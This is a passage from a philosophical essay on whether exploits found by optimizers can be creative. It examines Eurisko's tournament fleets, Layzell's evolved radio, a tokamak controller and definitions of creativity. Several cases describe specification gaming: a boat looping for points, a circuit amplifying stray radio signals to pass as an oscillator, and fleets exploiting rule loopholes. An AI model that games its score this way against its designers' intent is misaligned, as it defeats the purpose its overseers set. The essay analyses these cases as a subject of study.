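This weakens the argument that exploits can't be creative when judged by g because they score low on it. The plasma controller exploited a gap between the objective and the designers' intent, because the reward didn't account for the strain, but it still achieved most of what the designers wanted. The controller doesn't count as an exploit if the term covers only solutions that are nearly worthless by the designers' intent. But if the term covers any solution that benefits from a missing limit, some exploits have considerable value by that intent and can meet the value criterion.

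### Whether designers can approve whatever they like

Judging a result's value by whether its designer endorses it afterward seems suspect, because designers could then make anything valuable by approving of it. Clark and Amodei could have said they had wanted the lagoon loop all along. Researchers also have a motive to approve of surprises, because an unexpected discovery makes a better paper than a failed run.

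The objection refutes the view that approval *creates* value. But designers can also approve of a result for reasons they had before seeing it. In March 2014, Krenn wanted more complex entanglement from the equipment in his laboratory. By that standard, a ten-dimensional state was already better than a nine-dimensional one when he still believed ten was impossible. A colleague who knew what he was looking for could have predicted that he would be pleased.

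The physicists' refusal was just as predictable. According to Riedmiller, engineers already avoided using those coils to stabilise the plasma because they knew it was bad for the machine. Felici also lists monitoring "coil current and force limits" among the simulation software's functions. Concern about forces on the coils was evidently a normal part of running a tokamak before the physicists saw this result.

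If approval depends on prior reasons, it can also be mistaken. If the tenth dimension had come from an error in Krenn's simulator, the program would have reported the design in the same way, and Krenn might have been just as excited. But he wanted experiments that would work on a real optical table, so his approval would have been wrong by his own standards. He and Zeilinger had good reason to spend days finding out how the design worked, which they would not have had if his approval were enough to give the design value.

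On this view, endorsement is evidence about the designer's aims and limits rather than a separate standard. It is especially informative about those that nobody thought to mention until a result satisfied or violated them. The boat's designers could still have praised the loop, but the praise would have been hard to reconcile with their reasons for choosing a racing game.

The reply doesn't remove all of the designer's discretion, because prior reasons can conflict. The tokamak team wanted to find out what reinforcement learning could do, but also wanted a working tokamak. Probably nobody had decided in advance how much strain on the machine a successful demonstration justified. In giving their verdict, the physicists were partly reporting what they had always cared about and partly settling a question that had never come up. Their discretion was still limited, since they could have tolerated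 a few more runs but couldn't sensibly have decided that a broken tokamak didn't matter.

It is harder to say what prior reasons imply about benefits that nobody foresaw. While analysing the program's results, Krenn's group noticed that the numbers of ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs were 1, 1, 6 and 6240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that the same sequence appears in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Physicists can now draw a quantum experiment as a graph, with a point for each photon path and a line for each photon pair, and use theorems about graphs to learn what the experiment can produce.

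One question of this kind, about states in which all the photons share the same "colour", became a conjecture in 2017. According to the conjecture, experiments of this type can produce such states in at most three dimensions with four photons and only two dimensions with six or more. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by an AI system that rules out every case with at least as many dimensions as photons. It also lists a computer-checked proof of the remaining cases from September 2026, so the conjecture is now a theorem.

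Krenn had no reason in 2014 to want a link between optics and graph theory. Wanting to learn something new about quantum experiments is too broad to count as one, because a reason that broad would also cover every instructive failure, including the boat's loop. A prior reason limits what a designer can endorse only if some results would not meet it. Wanting "more complex entanglement from these components" is specific enough, because most of the set-ups the program tried did not meet it. By that standard, the ten-dimensional state was valuable as soon as it proved sound, and it would have been no less valuable to Krenn's original project if nobody had looked up the numbers.

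## Eurisko's tournament fleets: experts and officials as judges of value

Krenn and the plasma physicists judged results from their own projects, but some theories of creativity leave that judgment to other people, usually experts in the domain. A war-game tournament from the early 1980s is a hard case for these theories. The officials declared a partly computer-designed fleet the winner two years in a row, changed the rules that had made it work, and then, according to the programmer, asked him to stay away.

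### Ninety-six ships

In *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and fights the other players' fleets. Battles leave little room for tactics, so the better design usually wins. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour and fuel, with roughly ten possible values each. That allows some 10⁵⁰ different designs, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships.

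Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used the game to test his program Eurisko, which searched for new concepts in a subject and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide the search. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that he typed in 146 concepts for the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The program altered fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the two designs, formed general rules that would have favoured the winner, tested those rules on earlier battles and used the best ones to guide further changes.

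Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California. Seventy-five of them were slow and thickly armoured, with dozens of small weapons and no big gun. Most other entrants brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each, which the game's own designers had concluded from a mathematical model was best. In a typical first exchange of fire, Lenat lost about 15 ships and the enemy lost 5, but that was only 16% of Lenat's fleet and 25% of the enemy's. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

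Some of the program's discoveries were quirks of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, still enough to run the ship. In one simulation, a losing side's last vessel was a tiny lifeboat that survived round after round because nothing could hit it. The program made such a ship a standard part of the fleet. It also designed a slow, unarmoured ship with an easily aimed weapon, solely to destroy opponents' lifeboats.

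The lifeboat mattered in the final, where the opponent also had heavy armour and few large weapons. Lenat pointed out to him that if Eurisko's fleet was losing, it could leave the unhittable lifeboat at the front, withdraw its other ships for repairs and effectively start the battle again, as many times as it took to get ahead. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

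For 1982 the organisers banned repairs and made large weapons much cheaper. The changes made many of the program's best designs illegal or useless, but one general heuristic, choosing a nearly extreme solution, still worked. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour at all. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had at the first fleet, but it won. Lenat did not enter again. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) reports his explanation that the organisers would have discontinued the tournaments if he had won in 1983. "I had no desire to see that happen," Lenat said.

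### How much rests on Lenat's word

Almost all of this comes from Lenat, since Johnson's article relies on an interview with him, though some of it has other support. In Munn, Clark and colleagues' *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 discussion from a players' mailing list, Clark reports that a Traveller journal printed the 1981 fleet. The journal called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer. The listed ships total 96, with 75 of the main type, as Lenat wrote. None of the crew sizes in the version posted to the mailing list is 101, so the crew trick may belong to some other design. The journal's list is good evidence that the fleet existed and won, but not that a program designed it.

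Doug Housman, one of the people who ran tournaments, opens his *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft in a file dated February 1982, by observing that sleek "Star Destroyers" had not won in 1981, "contrary to many expectations". He reports that the winners were "Rocks" and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. He mentions neither Lenat nor Eurisko, and he writes of tournaments in the plural. Lenat says that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. So other people were building fleets of this kind, and the organisers would probably have had a problem with them even if Lenat had not entered.

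Lenat told Johnson that the organisers did not announce the final 1982 rules until about a week before the tournament. That may be true, but Lenat's files at Stanford included a copy of Housman's draft, so he probably had some warning five months earlier. Lenat is the only source for the threat to end the tournaments. It must have come after he wrote the 1983 paper, because he ends his account of the game there by looking forward to that July's new rules.

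More of the story may become checkable. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's old files, including Eurisko and Traveller material, turned up in a public archive in November 2023. A GitHub project, seveno4's *EURISKO*, has since made the program available to run. A new run could test whether the program finds this kind of fleet, but it could not recover Lenat's own choices. Each morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, he read the results, threw out heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he liked.

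He therefore divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, and he recognised the rest. The percentages are only an estimate, but Lenat was writing to show that his program could make discoveries, and he could easily have claimed more for it. Because he helped select the designs, a kind of expert judgement entered the process before any tournament official saw the result, though Lenat's expertise was in artificial intelligence and he had never played the game.

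### Two designers, two verdicts

Lenat wrote the code that rewarded Eurisko's fleets for winning simulated battles, and the game's designers wrote the rules that this code copied. Lenat and the designers had different purposes, whereas in the earlier cases the people who wrote the objective were also the people whose purpose it was supposed to serve.

Lenat wanted to win the tournament and to show that a program could make new discoveries. The fleets did both, so judged by his intent they had high worth as well as a high score. He admitted that they would be useless for anything else. He wrote that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" and little that would apply to real naval design. He considered this "not in itself bad" because nobody had asked the program for designs that would work in real navies.

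The game's designers left no statement of what they wanted, but they can't have wanted fleets like Eurisko's. Their rules are a simulation, and they expected fleets that resembled plausible navies. Kenneth Hagler, a player on the mailing list, examined the 1981 designs and found that no ship in the fleet could make an interstellar jump without detachable fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait 30 days for the whole force to run out of fuel. This weakness would have been fatal in the imaginary universe that the rules were supposed to represent, though, as Hagler says, it doesn't matter in a one-off tournament.

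Housman's draft is a fair guide to which features troubled the organisers:

| Feature of the 1981 fleet | Rule that made it work | Change that Housman proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Masses of small missile weapons | Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Limited ammunition for each launcher |
| A token laser to absorb damage | Hits weakened a lone battery gradually instead of destroying it | One hit destroys a turret battery, except on very small ships |
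| A ship that nothing could hit | Modifiers could make a hit impossible | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| Retreat and repair without limit | Fleets could repair ships during a battle | No repairs in tournaments |

These were proposals, and only the ban on repairs also appears in Lenat's account of what changed. They fit the idea that the fleets exploited the game's rules. Whether the fleets exploited Eurisko's objective depends on whose intent that objective is taken to express. This can't be determined from the code, because Lenat was using other people's rules for his own purpose.

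### How a field selects

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi suggested in 1988 that researchers should ask where creativity is, instead of what it is. His answer, the systems model, has three parts. A *domain* is a body of accepted knowledge and practice, such as chess theory or organic chemistry. A person learns the domain and produces a variation on it. The *field*, the people with a say over the domain, then decides whether to keep the variation. Its members, whom Csikszentmihalyi calls gatekeepers, typically include editors, teachers, critics and prize committees. If they accept the variation, it becomes part of the domain that the next person learns and may vary again.

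Csikszentmihalyi intended the comparison with evolution. Most variations disappear, and one that nobody keeps has no more effect on the culture than a mutation that leaves no descendants has on a species. He concluded that creativity happens in the interaction of all three parts and cannot be a property of the person or the product alone. Critics' opinion of Raphael has risen and fallen over the centuries, and Csikszentmihalyi accepted the strange consequence that Raphael was creative in the sixteenth century and again in the nineteenth, but not in between.

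The idea that acceptance matters is older than this model. Still and d'Inverno, in *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research* (2016), date the modern science of creativity to J. P. Guilford's 1950 address to the American Psychological Association, which described creative people as people with novel ideas. Three years later, Morris Stein added acceptance to novelty, defining a creative work as a novel work that a group, at some point in time, accepts as "tenable or useful or satisfying".

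Stein's definition is easier to satisfy than Csikszentmihalyi's model because it requires acceptance by only one group at one time. The tournament officials accepted the 1981 fleet as tenable when they let it compete and declared it the winner, and no later rule could undo that acceptance. On Stein's definition, the fleet was creative from then on, if it was new. But the racing boat's loop could qualify just as easily if a few people who enjoy watching programs go wrong found it satisfying. The acceptance requirement excludes very little unless there is some restriction on who belongs to the group.

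In 1982, Teresa Amabile turned expert opinion into a method for measuring creativity. In her consensual assessment technique, people who know a domain rate a set of products for creativity. They work separately, use their own idea of what creativity is, and compare the products with each other instead of with an absolute standard. If their ratings agree closely enough, the average is the product's score. The method has worked well for collages, poems and other products that have no right answer, and nobody has to define exactly what makes a collage creative.

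Nobody seems to have tried this method on Traveller fleets, but the results might have depended on when the judges were asked. Suppose five experienced players had rated the 1981 fleet on the morning of the tournament, when people were laughing at it, and each had given it 2 out of 7. Five others, rating it that evening after it had won, might each have given it 6. Both panels would pass the test of reliability because the judges within each agree perfectly, but that agreement shows only that they share a standard, and they may all be making the same mistake.

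### The same reception, then a different one

AlphaGo's Move 37 fits the systems model almost perfectly. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an interview with David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, who explains why the move was so shocking. It was a "shoulder hit", which Go players learn from a young age to play only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. People who first thought the operator had made a mistake later came to see the move as reasonable, and Silver says it is now part of Go knowledge.

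A later version, AlphaGo Zero, had a larger effect of this sort. By playing against itself, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over a very long time, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. According to Silver, players have studied the new sequences and made them the norm in top competitions. The field has therefore kept the program's variation, and new players now learn it as part of the domain.

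The fleets began in much the same way. Experts laughed, the fleet won, and a journal printed the design where other players could copy it. Housman even expected missiles and rocks to "continue to gain in advantage", as if the design were about to become standard. The Traveller organisers then changed the rules so that the fleet would no longer be good play, rather than revising their idea of good play as Go players had after Move 37.

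The organisers rewrote parts of the rulebook because of fleets like Eurisko's, so in one sense the fleets changed their domain more than Move 37 changed Go. Csikszentmihalyi counts a contribution as creative if it changes a domain with the field's consent. Counting the fleets on this basis would be perverse, like saying that burglars have contributed to the craft of making locks, because the field reacted to the fleets but didn't adopt them.

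The racing boat's loop is a similar case. Newcomers to AI safety research learn about it early, but as a warning, and nobody adopted it as a technique. Being kept as an example of what to avoid shouldn't count towards a thing's value. The 1981 fleet was briefly part of the Traveller player's repertoire, as Move 37 is part of the Go player's, but it is now mainly a lesson for people who write rules.

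### What a ban is evidence of

The organisers' decision to change the rules is poor evidence that the fleets were ineffective. They would have had no reason to ban repairs if repairing ships behind an unhittable lifeboat had been a losing tactic. In Go, White gets extra points because Black moves first. Officials similarly raised the number of points over the past century as it became clear how much the first move was worth, and nobody took the change to mean that Black's openings had been bad.

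The decision is much better evidence that the fleets spoiled the game. Housman complains of battles that lasted more than 400 turns, in one case 550, without a result. He had tried his changes in consolation rounds and reports that they produced more variety in ship design. That variety is presumably a large part of why people enjoy a game about designing ships. If one kind of fleet beats everything else, everybody has to bring it, and players have less room to be creative the following year.

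The fleets were excellent for winning under the 1981 rules but bad for keeping the contest worth entering. Similarly, the plasma physicists acknowledged that the strategy they refused was new. A field may reject something it admires in order to protect a purpose that the thing would damage.

If Lenat's account of his departure is right, the organisers objected to a 1983 fleet that didn't exist yet, so they can't have been judging its value. The systems model describes how a field chooses among variations that people have produced, but here the officials excluded a source of variations in advance. They may have thought that competing against a computer was unfair, or that it would drive away the people who paid to enter. Derek Wildstar, another member of the mailing list, wondered whether the publisher would have barred a human who had won two years in a row. If it wouldn't have, the request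 is even weaker evidence of the designs' worth.

### Which field counts

People other than Traveller's officials could also accept or reject the fleets. The editors of *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading research journal, published Lenat's paper, and the fleets became his best-known evidence that a program could discover things. Opponents acknowledged the fleets' strength by resigning. Professional naval designers would presumably have had no interest in them.

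A defender of the model can answer that each of these groups governs a different domain. On this view, the fleets were a creative contribution to research on machine discovery but not to Traveller, or not for long. This is coherent, and it resembles Colin's view that van Gogh's paintings and a crow's tool are creative by different norms. But the model then can't settle an argument between someone who admires an exploit and someone who doesn't if they belong to different fields. They will first have to agree on the domain, and their disagreement about value is likely to become a disagreement about which domain applies.

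Members of a single field also disagree. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum discussion started by a player who posts as Pete, people were still arguing about the 1981 fleet some 35 years later. One says the officials should never have let it compete, because its detachable fuel tanks met the letter of the rule about interstellar jumps but not the principle. Another quotes the rule, which required the squadron to be capable of a certain jump, and points out that it doesn't require the ships to be able to leave again. He thinks organisers who want realism have to write it into the rules beforehand, because otherwise an appeal to realism could rule out any clever idea.

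Pete takes a position between them that seems the most sensible. He considers the main fleet of armoured missile ships fair by both the letter and the spirit of the rules, because it applied a well-known principle about the advantage of numbers in combat, but he calls the lifeboat tactic "way over the line". Officials can't rule that 75 ships are creative and seven others a cheat, because they can only admit a whole fleet, disqualify it or declare it the winner.

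The people who hold power in a field may not be the right people to judge creative value. The organisers knew the game well, but they also had a tournament to run and customers to keep. Amabile's method removes some of these pressures by having judges work alone with nothing at stake. Csikszentmihalyi's gatekeepers are rarely in that situation, and he didn't assume they were. Because his model includes whoever actually decides, for whatever reasons, it is more realistic about how domains change, but the decision is a less reliable sign of value.

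### Whether a field can be wrong

The players who jeered in 1981 wrongly expected the fleet to lose. Lenat suggests that they were designing by analogy with what works in real life, while the program could explore the rules "with few preconceptions" because it had no common sense. The players' expertise was a handicap here because the game's rules, though modeled on the real world, differed from it in places where no human player had looked very hard.

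However, if a product has no creative value until the field accepts it, it's difficult to say that a field ever overlooks creative work. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900, sixteen years after his death. On a strict reading of the systems model, the experiments had no creative value until then, so we couldn't say that biologists had failed to see it, although that is the natural way to describe what happened.

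Csikszentmihalyi's defenders can explain why people talk of failure in such cases. Later biologists judged the earlier ones by the standards of a domain that had since changed, so "they missed it" means that one field disagrees with another. This paraphrase works, but it leaves out the reason the later biologists would give. They would say that Mendel's ratios were correct in 1866 and explained something that no other theory explained. Their approval depended on facts about the work, just as Krenn's depended on whether the design would function on a real optical table.

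The better defence is about knowledge. Csikszentmihalyi argued that nobody can tell whether an idea is valuable until other people have evaluated it, and that without such a check there is no way to separate a creative person from a deluded one. This is often true, since a painter or a philosopher has little to appeal to except the judgement of people who know the subject. But it doesn't follow that value consists in being approved, any more than a disease consists in being diagnosed. The argument is also less true of the cases in which optimizers do best, because those have a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lenat knew from thousands of simulated battles that his fleet was effective before the experts judged it. But he would have had to ask the players whether a tournament full of such fleets would be worth holding, because the simulations didn't test that.

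Another reply is that the model describes how recognition works and is meant to explain why some novelties spread and others vanish, so critics have mistaken its subject. Csikszentmihalyi did allow that people can be original or "personally creative" without changing any domain, but he reserved the word "creative" on its own for those who do change one. Abraham's anchovy cocktail is then no counterexample, because Csikszentmihalyi would have counted it as personal creativity.

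As an account of recognition, the model is convincing and handles the tournament well. It explains why a move that left Go as enjoyable as before could enter the domain and why a fleet that threatened to end the contest could not, though both had surprised the experts and won. But this reading makes the model less useful against exploits, because an official's refusal shows that an exploit went unrecognised and leaves open whether it deserved recognition. The claim about Raphael shows that Csikszentmihalyi sometimes meant something stronger, that recognition makes the difference between being creative and not. A defender can hold that view and accept that Mendel did nothing creative in his lifetime, or can give it up and look for value in the judges' reasons for their verdicts. Alan Dorin and Kevin Korb instead define creativity so that no gatekeeper has to be consulted about value.

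## The evolved radio: definitions of creativity that drop value

If creativity doesn't require value, a useless invention can be creative. Paul Layzell's electronics experiment is a good test of this idea. He tried to evolve one kind of circuit and sometimes got a radio receiver instead. The radio couldn't do the job he wanted, but he and a colleague, Jon Bird, thought it interesting enough to publish.

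### A circuit that borrowed its signal

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a resistor, which controls how quickly the charge drains away. Slow oscillations need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) explains that Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz) without capacitors.

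He built a test bed called the evolvable motherboard, a triangular grid of electronic switches that can wire up plug-in components in any combination. This experiment used ten transistors as the components. A computer stored each candidate circuit as a list of switch settings, set the switches accordingly and measured what the real circuit did. It then made new candidates by combining settings from the ones that scored well.

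The score rewarded a strong output, a frequency close to 25 kHz and a steady frequency. The computer took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds and measured steadiness by dividing the lowest frequency among them by the highest, so a perfectly regular signal got 1. Layzell had anticipated one stray signal that could fool the measurement, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, so only the strength of the output counted if the average frequency was 60 Hz or less.

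He also gave credit for strong output even when it was only noise, because transistors almost never oscillate by chance. In preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation, evolution had no partial successes to improve on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably, so they failed by the designer's intent. An oscilloscope showed that their signal was weak and its frequency jumped about. They had apparently amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

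The real oscillators had peculiarities too. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%. Like the plasma controller that strained its machine, these circuits met the stated aim but probably didn't do everything an engineer would want.

### A sensor that nobody had designed

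Bird and Layzell published the radio because of a problem in the study of sensors. Researchers often use artificial evolution to choose sensors for simulated robots, but a simulation contains only the stimuli a programmer has put into it. If the programmer leaves out radio waves, no simulated robot will discover that they are useful. Natural evolution is not limited to stimuli chosen by a programmer. For example, bones that once supported the gills of fish now carry sound in the ears of mammals.

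The motherboard did something similar when the tracks connecting its components became an aerial. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in this way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated iron threads that grew in a chemical solution when he passed a current through it. He trained one set of threads in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one by increasing the current whenever he liked the result.

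Like the racing boat, the radio showed that a score was badly written, but it was also an example of what some researchers wanted. Bird and Layzell say that how evolution could produce sensors that "tap new information channels" was an open question in their field, and the radio partly answered it. The radio doesn't seem to have changed the field much. According to *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for evolving robot sensors, most such work still chooses among ready-made sensors from a designer's library.

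The radio's value therefore came from a purpose that its score didn't measure and that Layzell's design brief didn't include. It also depended on somebody noticing the connection. If nobody in the laboratory had known the literature on sensors, the researchers would have recorded the same circuit as a bad result, but it would be strange to call it less creative for that reason.

### Improbable for engineers, likely for evolution

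In *Creativity Refined* (2012), Alan Dorin and Kevin Korb avoid this consequence by leaving value out of their definition of creativity. They want software to recognise creative results without asking anyone, so they need a measure that a computer can calculate. They also argue from history. People systematically underrated women's contributions to art and science, and Dorin and Korb think it would be perverse to conclude that those contributions were less creative. Many artists won recognition only after they died, but whatever made their work creative must have been there while they were working.

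As with Mendel, the neglect is a good reason not to make creativity depend on *recognised* value, but it doesn't show that value is irrelevant. A definition could require value without requiring gatekeepers to recognise it.

Dorin and Korb define creativity in terms of frameworks. A framework is any procedure with an element of chance that generates patterns, and their examples include Minimalism, quantum electrodynamics and biological evolution. They define creativity as introducing and using a framework that is relatively likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks are less likely to produce. For instance, a traditional way of designing chairs nearly always yields a square platform with a leg at each corner. A new approach is creative if it often yields chairs that the traditional one would hardly ever produce.

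Suppose we compare human engineers with evolution on the motherboard at making a 25 kHz oscillator. The probabilities below are invented, except for 0.5, which matches Layzell's ten successes in 20 runs.

| Resulting circuit | Human engineers | Evolution | Evolution ÷ engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with a capacitor | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillator without a capacitor | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |
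| Radio that passes for an oscillator | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

On these numbers, evolution is creative with respect to both circuits that lack a capacitor, but the radio counts 200 times as much as the oscillator that Layzell wanted. The gap isn't only an effect of the numbers, because engineers try not to build things that don't work, so failed designs of any particular kind are rare in their output. A measure of creativity that ignores value will tend to give higher scores to whatever competent people avoid.

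The result also depends on which earlier frameworks we count. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson had already evolved a circuit in real hardware that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. If his method would have produced a radio like Layzell's with probability 0.05, the ratio falls from 100,000 to 2. Dorin and Korb also hold that creativity belongs primarily to the framework, and that its products are creative only because of where they came from. Most of the credit for the radio would then go to the method of evolving circuits in hardware, which people invented.

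Choosing how to describe the pattern is harder. Engineers almost never make "a radio that passes for an oscillator", but they have made "a device that picks up radio waves" for over a century, and both descriptions fit the circuit. Dorin and Korb accept that probabilities depend on a culture's normal ways of measuring things, and they admit in a footnote that values influence which domains and frameworks people choose to examine. How people measure a circuit also depends on which of its features they care about, so value can affect the verdict without appearing in the definition.

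### Monkeys, nonsense and a survey

One might expect this definition to make random output the most creative of all. Programmers have tried using randomness to make software creative, with poor results. A program called Racter, for example, filled sentence templates with randomly chosen words, and its prose amused readers briefly and then bored them. Dorin and Korb answer that such programs vary their output only within narrow limits, so the novelty soon runs out. (They put Eurisko on the same list, saying that it produced interesting early results and then degenerated into triviality. They don't discuss its fleets.)

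They also consider monkeys that type at random and happen to produce an original sonnet. The monkeys are not creative, because many existing procedures have the same tiny chance of producing the sonnet. The new procedure has to make the result more probable than it was before, so an improbable result is not enough.

That deals with the monkeys but not with a procedure that reliably produces nonsense. Suppose someone picks an uninteresting 100-digit number and writes a program that prints it 99% of the time. A random-number generator, which Dorin and Korb count as a framework, would print that number with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If no earlier procedure was more likely to produce it, the new program is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely to do so as any of them. By this definition, it would be far more creative than the method that produced the radio.

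Dorin and Korb could say that the number would soon bore everybody, but they treat boredom as part of the psychology of creativity, which they keep separate from their "objective" definition. They could also require a framework to keep producing new patterns, but the programmer could meet that requirement with a long list of equally pointless numbers.

A survey by Dorin and other colleagues provides some evidence that the definition matches ordinary judgements. Visitors to a gallery, and later to a website, used software that displayed 16 abstract textures. They picked one, the software bred 16 more from it, and they continued for as long as they liked. Fifteen of each new set came from ordinary mutation and recombination. The software chose the last one in one of three ways, fixed for each user: at random, to be as different as possible from its parent, or as the best of a sample on a simplified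 version of Dorin and Korb's measure.

Afterwards the users rated the images. The simplified measure did significantly better than maximum difference on three of six scales. It also did better than random choice on the novelty of the final image and the creativity of the images suggested along the way. Of its users, 55% said they felt able to control the quality of the images through their selections, compared with 40% for maximum difference and 31% for random choice.

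Dorin and Korb are right to draw only a tentative conclusion. The measure picked one image in 16, and the users bred only from images they had selected, presumably because they liked them. The survey suggests that the measure helps when people are also choosing by taste, but it doesn't test whether people would call something creative if they considered it worthless.

### Who benefits from the radio

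Oliver Bown, another researcher on computer creativity, thinks there are two kinds of creativity, only one of which involves value. In adaptive creativity, a system makes something new that benefits the system itself, as when an animal solves a problem in a new way. Generative creativity is making something new whether or not the system benefits. Bown (2012), in *Generative and Adaptive Creativity*, gives the example of a computer that produces spirograph patterns. He is willing to call this creativity, though a very weak form of it.

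He also considers natural evolution mainly generative. A peacock's tail helps the peacock attract a mate, but evolution itself does not benefit from it. By the same reasoning, the radio was an example of generative creativity, because Layzell's algorithm did not benefit from finding it.

The classification fits imperfectly, because Bown says that a generative outcome has an explanation but no reason, whereas an adaptive outcome exists because it can satisfy a function. The radio exists because it satisfied the function that Layzell wrote to score circuits. Bown presumably includes both benefit and function in his account of adaptive creativity because they usually go together. But an exploit does exactly what the scoring function rewards without benefiting anyone.

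We could also count the person as part of the system. Bown thinks software that breeds images from a person's choices can be adaptively creative only in combination with that person. If we treat Layzell and his motherboard as one system, that system did benefit, though the benefit was a publication about sensors rather than an oscillator.

### Imagination without value

In *Creativity Without Value* (2018), the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird (not the Bird who wrote about the radio) replace value with imagination. They define being creative as being disposed to have many new ideas, to produce them by using the imagination, and to carry them through. Some of their examples are harmful inventions, like the failed torture device, but others are merely useless. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri published several attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. They failed and other mathematicians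 ignored them, yet historians of mathematics regard them as creative.

Hills and Bird also argue that people can recognise creativity without assessing value. The Britannia Bridge of 1850 had to carry trains across wide spans, and its engineer built it from two rectangular iron tubes. We can see that this was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or whether anybody benefited from the railway. That seems right, but part of what we notice is that the tubes solved the problem. The example shows that we can recognise creativity without judging the worth of the end, though we may still have to judge whether the means worked. Livingston requires only that second kind of value.

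Hills and Bird's best argument concerns the astronomer William Herschel. He discovered Uranus and infrared radiation, but he also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun was cool and inhabited. They find it implausible that creativity gave him his good ideas and some other trait gave him the bad ones.

The argument applies even better to optimizers. Dharna and colleagues observe that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, and Layzell's experiment is an unusually clear example. The same algorithm, with the same ten transistors and the same scoring rule, produced both the oscillators and the radios, which were failures.

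Still, the same ability can produce results that deserve different descriptions. An archer uses the same skill for every arrow, but we don't call the misses good shots. Hills and Bird are defining a trait, so they can reasonably say that Herschel was just as creative when he was wrong. But that doesn't show that each of his ideas was creative, or that the radio was.

An optimizer would easily meet some of Hills and Bird's conditions. Layzell's algorithm produced plenty of candidates, and some were new. Whether it carried its ideas through depends on whether a program can have motivation, which is part of the dispute about agency. Hills and Bird also require imagination, which they think of as a search through a space of possibilities. That is a fair description of artificial evolution. But they also hold that imagination represents things, as when someone imagines a bridge and has a bridge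 in mind.

The list of switch settings arguably represented a circuit, but nothing in the computer represented radio waves, an aerial or the other machines in the room. The algorithm therefore could not have imagined the most surprising thing about the radio, even in a generous sense of "imagined". Krenn's program came closer to imagining its results, because it calculated the quantum state each experiment would produce before anybody built it. On this definition, an exploit inside a simulation might count as imaginative when a similar exploit in real hardware does not.

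Requiring imagination also helps with the 100-digit number. The usual argument for requiring value is Kant's remark about original nonsense, and Hills and Bird reply that nonsense lacks more than value. It can't be a product of the imagination if it has no content, and if it has some, it may be creative to a very small degree. They add that Kant thought genius needed the discipline of taste to make its products good, which suggests that genius alone could produce nonsense.

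They don't deny that creativity is often useful. Their companion article, *Against creativity* (2018), concludes that it has instrumental value at most, and only in the right circumstances. Those circumstances include good judgement about which new ideas are worth keeping. In Layzell's laboratory, people using an oscilloscope provided that judgement.

### Whether "creative" already contains praise

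Defenders of the value requirement can say that all these definitions describe something other than creativity. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams drew attention to "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling someone dogmatic, for example, means saying that they hold their beliefs firmly and criticising them for it. If "creative" is a thick concept, calling the radio creative means saying that it is new and that its novelty has some merit.

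This is more demanding than testing separately for novelty and value. Another philosopher, Catherine Elgin, invented the word "gred" for anything that is both good and red. A warm red mitten is gred, but its colour has nothing to do with its warmth. Dorin and Korb suggest that people who care about value can speak of "valued creativity", which risks joining two unrelated properties in the same way. For example, a circuit with a bizarre layout might be useful only because its parts are worth reselling. The evolved radio is a better candidate, because sensor researchers were interested in the very thing that was new about it, a sensor that no one had specified.

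People's reluctance to call a terrible crime creative is some evidence that the word carries praise. They tend to say they have to *admit* it was creative, and a purely descriptive word shouldn't cause such discomfort. But the discomfort might arise because people mostly hear the word applied to art, science and children's drawings, so it may sound approving even if approval isn't part of its meaning. Hills and Bird point out that a torturer's creativity makes his conduct worse, which is odd if calling him creative is praise.

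Berys Gaut's *The value of creativity* (2018) can explain this by separating being good of a kind from being good without qualification. A creative torture device is better as a torture device, but its creativity isn't good without qualification, because torture devices are a bad kind of thing. A creative medical device is good in both ways.

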